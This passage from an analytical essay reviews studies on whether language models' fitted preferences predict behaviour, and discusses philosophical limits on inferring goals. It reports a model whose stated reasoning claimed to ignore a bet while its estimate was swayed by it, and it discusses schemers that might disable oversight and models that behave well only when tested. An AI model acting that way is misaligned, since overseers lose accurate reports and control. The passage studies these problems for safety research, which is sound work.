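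High accuracy also doesn't show that the ranking reflects what the model wants. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models to rank a set of entities by preference and, as a control, to rank them alphabetically. The alphabetical rankings were nearly perfect. A utility fitted to a model's answers about which of two names comes first in the alphabet would therefore predict held-out answers extremely well, but it wouldn't show that the model wants names to come earlier in the alphabet.

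A direct behavior model might do well on these pairs too. Many of the outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's study state how many lives are saved, so a rule that favors the larger number could predict some of the choices. Another language model might also predict them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping training data. If an observer can predict one model's choices from another's, their rankings may come largely from text that both were trained on. The rankings would be no less the models' own, since people also get many of their values from what they read, but the observer could predict the choices without attributing a goal.

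### Outcomes made better or worse

To predict a choice about a new outcome, an observer needs an assumption about how that outcome relates to the old ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made the modest assumption that a model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should still prefer it when the outcome has more of what makes it desirable.

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. A ladder about an endangered species might run from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it completely. After human reviewers corrected the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked their order, 100 of 146 remained. Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, one for each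 ladder and statement, showing how often the model chose each version over the statement. Ajayi and colleagues counted a curve as coherent if it never fell from one version to the next.

| Model | Coherent curves without reasoning (%) | Coherent curves with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
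| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – |

Reasoning before answering helped every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less coherent. Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, and the small Llama model did better than either when none of them reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

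When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the one intended to be better 97.3 percent of the time on average. A falling curve therefore usually contradicts the model's own answers, so it is hard to attribute the fall to a badly ordered ladder.

But a curve fails this measure if a better version wins just one fewer of its 20 comparisons than the version below it, while a flat curve always passes, even if the model is ignoring the change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table, and its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores. A flat curve may be reasonable if the outcome is far better or far worse than the alternative in every version, so neither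 the score nor the share of curves with a reliable trend is enough on its own to show which model has more orderly preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model in which each step up the ladder changes the log-odds of a choice by a fixed amount. Its predictions for held-out choices had an average AUC of 91.8 percent. (AUC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no".) Shuffling the steps lowered the average to 66.4 percent. So an observer can predict quite well how models will respond to a large improvement, but should be less confident about a small one. She should also consider the subject matter, because with reasoning, the models' curves were coherent 89 percent of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only 39 percent for personal freedom.

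### A neighboring decision

A fitted utility would be more useful if it predicted the model's decisions on a different kind of request. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. If there were ten paintings, guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time, so the utilities do help predict these answers, though far less accurately than they predict choices on held-out pairs.

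Slama and colleagues found a closer match. They had each model choose between the two entities in every possible pair from a set of 72, for a total of 2,556 pairs, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In separate conversations, a user asked the model which of two entities to donate to. Ratings based on this advice had a rank correlation of .94 to .98 with the ratings from the model's own choices, where 1 means an identical order. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were .80 to .91. Models also refused more often to advise on donations to entities they ranked low.

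The conversations were separate, so the models can't just have been staying consistent with an earlier answer, as Jaipersaud and Creager's model may have been. The preferences therefore predict advice, which matters for users who don't know that a model has them.

It is less clear that the models want the money to go to the entities they recommend. A model could answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" by judging which entity does more good. If it judges this consistently, its answers will match even if it doesn't care where the money goes. The prompt also told models that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

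Even a small change in the question can make a model's numerical estimates inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the user would be indifferent between them when the second is $50 cheaper. Ford and colleagues asked for both the maximum prices and the price differences, and found large, persistent disagreements between them, so no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but the results show that a model's answers in one format can be a poor guide to the size of its answers in another.

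### Working for a preferred outcome

A person who wants to win a prize for a charity will usually try harder than one who doesn't care about it. Slama and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by telling them that each correct answer to a reading question would earn a donation for a named entity. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, two showed no reliable relationship, and the fifth tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred. The differences were tiny even where they were reliable. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

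They also gave the models 53 tasks that required tools such as web search and 16 cybersecurity tasks. Success would benefit either one of a model's five favorite entities or one of its five least favorite. None of the models showed a significant difference between the two cases, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

Reading questions leave a model little room to show extra effort, because each has one right answer and the model is probably trying to give it anyway. Zhou and Ackerman used tasks on which a model can nearly always do better. The seven models they tested wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that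 model's ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text was better without seeing what the prompt had promised.

| Change in the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting text (%) |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2 |
| An exhortation to do well instead of none | 76.8 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) instead of "skilled" | 61.2 |
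| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5 |

The 51.2 percent comes from 8,400 pairs of texts and is statistically indistinguishable from 50. Its confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so a small effect is still possible. The exhortation made essays about 17 words longer on average, while the preferred outcome added about 0.3 words.

The other rows in the table make the result much more informative. The exhortation row, like the separate ability checks in other experiments, shows that the models could have written better texts and that the judges would have noticed. The rows for harmful outcomes show that a promised consequence can affect a model's work, at least when its developers have probably trained it to avoid contributing to such outcomes.

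Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the incentives were too weak. Larger differences in utility between the two outcomes didn't lead to larger differences in quality. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

One untested assumption is that the model believes the sponsor exists and that a better text will make the outcome more likely. Without both beliefs, a model that cares about the outcome has no reason to work harder. A model that regards the competition as fictional could have strong preferences and still ignore the prize. The exhortation doesn't depend on these beliefs, because a model can follow it as an instruction.

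### Preferences that do affect other answers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that some outcomes influenced models' work in ways users hadn't asked for. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of how many spots all living giraffes have in total. The user mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. Most of the models gave higher estimates when a high estimate would help the good cause than when a low one would.

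In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million, then lowered its assumptions step by step until it reached 36 million. Its summarized reasoning repeatedly included statements that it was ignoring the bet and answering honestly. The bet's influence became clear only from comparing the two versions of the prompt, so someone who relied on the model's account of its motives would have missed it.

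Betley and colleagues also report an experiment in which models worked more persistently to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and didn't find it, but this result counts against the general claim that models' preferences never affect how hard they work. It is only one exploratory result, though, and a money transfer benefits the recipient directly, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning a prize.

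Most of these tests don't show that a fitted utility can predict new behavior, because Betley and colleagues usually inferred the model's values from the same biased answers that the values were meant to explain. In one exception, they first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. Then, in separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. In GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the stated preferences, even when the model had a clock it could have used to choose randomly. The stated preferences therefore predicted behavior in a new situation, where the user had asked for a choice that didn't depend on preferences.

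Another way to make preferences matter is to have the model do the task it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models, which chose between two tasks at a time. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues compared tasks that required similar amounts of text, so a general preference for short answers doesn't explain the difference.

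Wang and colleagues also let the models write about anything they liked. A classifier labeled 84 percent of these essays "contemplative". The researchers then had a language model write questions that would elicit similar essays, and mixed them with questions from Quora. Nearly every model chose to answer the new questions over every type of Quora question. The models' free writing seems to have predicted their choices between tasks, but they may have chosen the new questions because those were better written. A language model wrote the new questions, while people wrote the Quora questions, and Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written questions. To rule this out, someone could have a language model rewrite the Quora questions in the same style.

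Even when a model must do the task it chooses, it is still forced to pick between two options, and a model with no preference among tasks has no reason to choose carefully. Several models also strongly favored whichever option came first or second. More capable models seemed to have fewer cycles in their preferences among occupational tasks, such as work in real estate or finance, but this trend was no longer reliable once Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias. The study also doesn't show whether a model works less carefully on a tedious task when it has no choice, which is what an employer would most want to predict.

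### Predicting the effect of a prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to structural models in economics. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, they estimate beliefs and preferences separately and then use them to predict the effect of an intervention. The four models they studied read descriptions of patients and, for each patient, either diagnosed a certain disease, ruled it out, or referred the patient onward without deciding. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability p that the patient had the disease.

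A model that wants to avoid costly errors should compare three expected costs:

- diagnosing the disease costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm;
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a missed case;
- deferring has a fixed cost.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 0.2, diagnosing the disease and ruling it out each have an expected penalty of 0.8, so the model should defer. If the probability is 0.05, ruling the disease out has an expected penalty of only 0.2, so the model should rule it out. Yamin and colleagues assumed that models make such choices in the soft-optimal way and looked for the penalties that best explained the models' decisions.

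The best choice under the resulting costs matched the model's own choice in 61 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. That is partly accommodation, since the costs were fitted to the same decisions. The costs that models stated when asked directly matched only 24 to 58 percent of their decisions.

Yamin and colleagues tested the fitted error weights on new prompts that told the models how much weight to give each kind of error. They predicted how much each prompt would improve a model's decisions by replacing the fitted weights with the ones in the prompt and leaving the model's beliefs unchanged. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was .56, so the fitted weights helped somewhat to predict which models and tasks would improve most. A simpler rule, that a prompt helps most where the original decisions were worst, might have predicted some of these differences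 too.

They then gave the models the correct probability for each patient. This time, they predicted the benefit by correcting the model's beliefs and leaving its fitted costs unchanged. The correlation was −.26, so the benefits tended to be slightly smaller where the predictions were larger. The problem was that the costs changed. Some models deferred almost every time without a probability in the prompt, but became much more decisive when given one. The fitted costs also changed substantially when the prompt contained only the model's own earlier estimate, which should have added no new information.

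When Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs again to the decisions made under the new prompts, the correlations rose to .91 for the prompts about costs and .75 for those about probabilities. The formula can therefore describe the models' behavior under each prompt after being fitted to it, which is accommodation rather than prediction.

### Explaining the gap

Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the fitted utilities aren't desires in the way people's preferences are. A model asked to compare two outcomes can draw on everything it has read about which is better, without its answer having to motivate it afterwards. This explains why the rankings predict held-out pairs and donation advice so well but barely affect the quality of a model's work. But the explanation doesn't fit the giraffe estimates or the supposedly random picks, in which models favored certain outcomes although the user had asked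 them not to. The values behind the giraffe estimates may not be the ones in the fitted rankings, but the random picks followed preferences that the models had stated beforehand.

Alternatively, a model's preferences may depend on the format of the question. Yamin and colleagues' fitted costs changed when a prompt repeated the model's own estimate, and Ford and colleagues got incompatible values when they asked about the same items in two ways. Such preferences could guide choices in one format and still be useless for predicting behavior in another. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the bet influenced the answer to the giraffe question, which asks for an estimate rather than a choice between outcomes.

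A model could also have a general preference that a stronger one usually outweighs. Slama and colleagues point out that developers train models intensively to be helpful, so a model may do its best for every user, regardless of who benefits. The exhortation results count against the simplest version of this idea, because the models clearly weren't already doing their best. But a model could aim for an ordinary standard of work unless someone asks for more. A weak preference would then show mainly where it conflicts little with the stronger one, for example when a model can pick one activity over another or adjust an uncertain estimate.

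The results so far fit a mixture of the last two explanations better than the view that models have no motivating preferences at all. They don't support treating a fitted utility as the model's goal in general. For example, GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives is a good reason to check its advice on allocating aid, but weak evidence that the model would work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

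To separate the explanations, an experimenter could fit a model's utilities for a set of charities and then have it buy office supplies as an agent, without asking it to compare the charities. Two shops would sell the same goods at the same price, and each shop's page would mention that it donates to a different charity. The experimenter would swap the shops' order and check that the model read both pages. If the model's preferences affect only direct comparisons, it should use both shops equally often. If it has a weak general preference, it should favor the shop that supports the charity it ranks higher. The experimenter could then raise that shop's price gradually to find out how much of the user's money the model would spend on its preference.

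## Whether the test only moves the underdetermination

Suppose the model in the office-supplies experiment always buys from the shop that supports the charity it ranks higher. It may want that charity to get money, or it may favor the charity only when buying office supplies, or only when the price difference is within the range already tested. More tests could rule out each of these narrower goals, but similar goals would fit the new results too.

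The most general objection to the predictive test is that it doesn't settle what a system's goal is and only moves the choice to the observer's *inductive bias*, a preference among hypotheses that determines how to extrapolate beyond the data. After any finite number of tests, some goals will imply the same behavior in every situation tested but different behavior in others. The results can't distinguish between these goals, so anyone who picks one is relying on such a bias.

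### Goodman's problem, applied to a robot

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for every kind of generalization. He called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

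The robot with the moved charger raises the same problem. Suppose the charger could stand in any of 30 bays, the observer has tried ten of them, and the robot went to the charger every time. Its goal may be to reach the charger wherever it stands, or to reach it in those ten bays and go to the exit when the charger is in any other. Even if she tries an eleventh bay and the robot goes to the charger again, a goal that makes an exception only for the twelfth will still fit everything she has observed.

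There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which of the 20 untried bays are exceptions. If the observer thinks all of these goals are equally likely, she must give a probability of 1/2 to the robot going to the charger in the eleventh bay, because half of the goals make an exception for it. If the robot does go there, she can eliminate that half, but half of the remaining goals make an exception for the twelfth bay. However many bays she tries, she learns nothing about the next one. To learn about untried bays from her tests, she has to consider some goals more likely than others before she starts.

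The obvious reply, that a goal with exceptions is more complicated, depends on one's vocabulary, as Goodman pointed out. Call a thing *bleen* if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the color with an exception. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions.

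A trained system's "vocabulary" may also differ from ours. The CoinRun agent's designers would have found the goal "get the coin, unless it is somewhere it never was in training, and then run right" as contrived as grue, yet it describes the agent's behavior fairly well. "Run right" describes nearly the same behavior without an exception.

### The comparison with physics

Limited data are a problem for every science. All observations of falling objects so far also fit a law under which gravity reverses next year. Physicists ignore such laws, and few people conclude that physics is arbitrary. Someone who ignores goals with strange exceptions can say she is doing the same.

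She is right that the objection doesn't apply only to goals. But physicists' standards of simplicity have a long record of success, and we have no standards with a comparable record for the goals of trained networks. Our sense of which goals are natural comes mostly from predicting people and other animals, and the CoinRun agent shows that this sense can fail for a network.

Language models also make one grue-like goal realistic. A mouse can't know which mazes an experimenter has tried, but a language model can sometimes recognize a test. If a model always could, the goals "behave well" and "behave well when tested" would produce the same behavior in every test that anyone could run.

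### The observer's bias and the system's own

Training examples don't settle what a network should do in new situations, so its behavior there depends on its inductive bias. An observer predicts that behavior correctly when her own bias leads her to extend the examples in the same way.

The two biases can be very different even if the network has learned its task almost perfectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated records of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. A physicist would extend those orbits with Newton's law, under which the force depends on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of these forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They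 got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses and positions directly, the same search found the correct law.

The strange formulas show that the network hadn't extended what it had learned about orbits the way a physicist would. But the network may not have been calculating with those formulas, because a search of this kind always returns some formula.

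A network's bias may still make sense in light of its training. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones.

They measure bias by training a network further on many small, artificial sets of examples and seeing how it generalizes from each one. In Othello, a network biased toward the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board, and often different answers for games that lead to different boards. Networks that did better on these measures also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

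A researcher could adapt this method to goals by training 40 copies of the robot's network in buildings where the charger and the exit are always together, then separating the two and recording where each copy goes. If 36 copies go to the charger, she has reason to expect that a forty-first would too, whatever goal seems natural to her. She may have to measure the bias again for each kind of network, since Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape and an earlier maze agent mostly followed color.

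Even if we knew exactly what behavior is rewarded in training, we might still not know the AI system's goal. The forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses a way to predict a system's motivations by asking which ones would cause training to preserve them. It describes three candidates. A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something close to that, such as reward, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants to be selected because this will give it power to pursue some other long-term goal. A *kludge* has a mix of narrower aims that happened to do well in training, such as flattering users.

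If one way of behaving does best in training, all three will behave that way, but they may behave very differently in deployment. A schemer might disable oversight if it got the chance, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. Selection for behavior can't decide among the three, so the outcome depends partly on which motivation the network learns most easily. The post also warns that this model leaves out how an AI's reflection may change its motivations, which could matter more than anything else. If reflection does change them, an attribution that was correct during testing might later become false.

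### Goals that no behavior can tell apart

All the rivals so far would produce different behavior in some situation, even if nobody ever tests it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe rivals that would produce the same behavior in every situation. They imagine an observer who knows a person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that will never arise, and wants to split it into a reward function and a planner. If she assumes nothing about the planner, any reward function fits, because she can always define a planner that turns it into that policy.

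The table applies their main examples to a mouse that reliably goes to the cheese.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | What would help the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Get cheese | Chooses the best action | Giving it cheese |
| Avoid cheese | Chooses the worst action | Taking the cheese away |
| None | Makes these moves whatever the goal is | Nothing |
| Make exactly these moves | Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | Letting it move |
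| Avoid making these moves | Chooses the move with the lowest immediate reward | Stopping it |

All five pairs predict the same moves in every possible maze. The first two agree because exp(β × value) in the soft-optimal formula stays the same if β and the value both change sign. The theorems about recovering a reward from several environments avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the planner.

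One might hope that simplicity would favor the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each of the last three pairs in the table with a few more instructions. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
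3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction. "Avoid cheese and choose the worst action" is therefore about as simple as "get cheese and choose the best".

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language to make any particular pair short. The argument assumes a reasonable language, in which these basic operations take little code.

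Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the last three. A reasonable account of a person has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, and individuals change their minds about what is rational.

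These observations show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behavior, which is complex too. That program might combine the person's real goals with their real way of planning. The last three pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would have to contain it. A slight difference can matter, because the usual way of turning program length into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make a pair about 1,000 times less likely.

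But this reply doesn't help with the reversed signs. Programmers write some programs to maximize a reward and others to minimize a penalty, and neither kind is reliably shorter. So simplicity alone gives no good reason to say that the mouse wants cheese rather than that it hates cheese and plans backwards.

We can predict what the mouse will do without choosing between these pairs, but the choice matters if we want to help it, as the last column of the table shows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a helper who has not ruled out any reward function. Whatever she does, there is some reward function under which her action is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

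An observer can exclude the unwanted pairs by assuming that the mouse's planner usually picks better actions over worse ones, and that its goal concerns places or objects rather than its own moves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and show that she can't get them from behavior alone. They infer that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. This would also explain why predicting other people from their goals works so well, since the observer and the person she observes have similar biases.

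### Whether there is anything left to find out

On the meaning view of goal attributions, pairs that agree about all possible behavior make the same claim in different words. An instrumentalist, who regards goals as tools for prediction, can accept this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes Dennett as holding that several accounts of a system's intentions can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. An instrumentalist can also say that "the mouse hates cheese" misuses the word "hates", since we normally use it for agents that try to avoid what they hate.

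That reply works less well when both descriptions are natural. Take a man who keeps smoking, buys nicotine patches and says he is ashamed. He may want to quit but be weak-willed, or he may want to keep smoking and have people think he is trying to quit. Suppose both accounts, fully spelled out, predict exactly the same behavior for the rest of his life. A friend wondering whether to hide the man's cigarettes will probably still feel that one of the accounts is true. A consistent instrumentalist has to say that the friend's question is about which description to adopt, perhaps on ethical grounds, and not about a hidden fact.

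A realist holds that one of the accounts is true. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that steers behavior toward what is likely to achieve it. This definition suits realism, but a realist still has to explain what makes it true that a system is in one such state rather than another.

### What a look inside could add

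Evidence from inside a system can help most where the problem is limited data. If the observer can show that no part of the robot's program distinguishes one bay from another, the robot can't be making an exception for the twelfth bay, and she can rule out a million grue-like goals without trying any more bays. This kind of absence is much harder to show in a large neural network.

She could also look for a part of the system that redirects its behavior when she changes it. Suppose she finds the part of the mouse's brain that represents cheese and makes it represent seeds instead, and the mouse then uses all its usual skills to reach seeds. This would be good evidence against a planner that makes the same moves whatever the goal is. But she still couldn't tell whether the mouse wants seeds or hates them and plans backwards, because she could describe the same part as representing a reward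 or a penalty.

In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes the brain model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. An observer has to assume something to write such a function. She could assume that a goal is the part that redirects the system when changed, and she can at least check whether any part fits that description.

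Current methods seldom identify a goal from a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to predict a language model's next ten moves from that activity. After the model had reasoned, the best network identified the next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the best network got all of the next five moves right 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its coming moves. But the activity of a system following a stored route would too, so these results don't identify a goal.

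### The case against objective measurement

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behavior or internals. In their view, a measurement only shows how well a system fits the formal model a researcher chose.

Part of their case is the problem of detail, which is that one can always add another condition to a goal. For example, a mouse may want cheese only if it comes with olives. Goals may also depend on things outside the system. A mouse may search for something yellow without being aware that it is looking for cheese.

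The problem is harder when there are other agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To work out which, the first has to consider what the second expects it to do, and the calculations for such cases quickly become impractical.

To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They conclude that systems can carry out the same goal in so many ways that the goal has no recognizable signature inside them.

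The experiment shows that a task can be hard to read from raw weights, but anyone could probably have told the two groups apart by running the networks on examples of both tasks. The problem of detail is more serious, but when two versions of a goal lead to different behavior, an observer can test the difference that matters to her, for example by offering the mouse cheese without olives. She can't test every possible condition, but the same is true when she measures anything else that might have exceptions.

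A result can also depend on a model and still be objective in a useful sense. Anyone who uses the same list of goals, the same planner and the same record of behavior will calculate the same score. The choice of list and planner is open to dispute, and researchers should state it prominently, as Rajcic and Søgaard say. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings.

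Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how they behave, without trying to identify goals. This avoids arguments about what a mouse wants, but it still requires extrapolation, because someone has to decide which features of the simulation must match the real world for the behavior to carry over. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a version of this problem, since people may come to use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't include.

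### What the move gains

The objection is right that the predictive test can't work without an inductive bias. But an observer who states her bias can find out whether it misleads her. Suppose she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the robot treats all bays alike, where the alternative is that each bay has an even chance of being an exception. If the robot goes to the charger in ten new bays, her odds rise to about 9,200 to 1. A colleague who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the alternative would now give odds of about 114 to 1 against it. Although they began with opposite biases, they now expect nearly the same thing in the next bay. If the robot never makes mistakes, both would have had to give up the idea that it treats all bays alike if it had gone to the exit even once.

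The ten trips can't distinguish the plain goal from some others, such as one that makes an exception only for the thirtieth bay. If the observer thought this goal 1,000 times less likely than the plain one before the tests, she should still think so afterwards. She can support that judgment by showing that similar robots seldom make such exceptions, or that this robot can't tell one bay from another. Each argument relies on a further assumption, for example that the new robot resembles the earlier ones, but she can test that too.

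This process works badly when she can't safely try the situation that matters most. Rajcic and Søgaard note that simply watching what a dangerous system does in the real world would be irresponsible. If the thirtieth bay stands for a real chance to disable human oversight, she can try only imitations, which a capable system might recognize as such. Her prediction about the real situation then depends heavily on her bias, however well the system has behaved in the other 29 bays.
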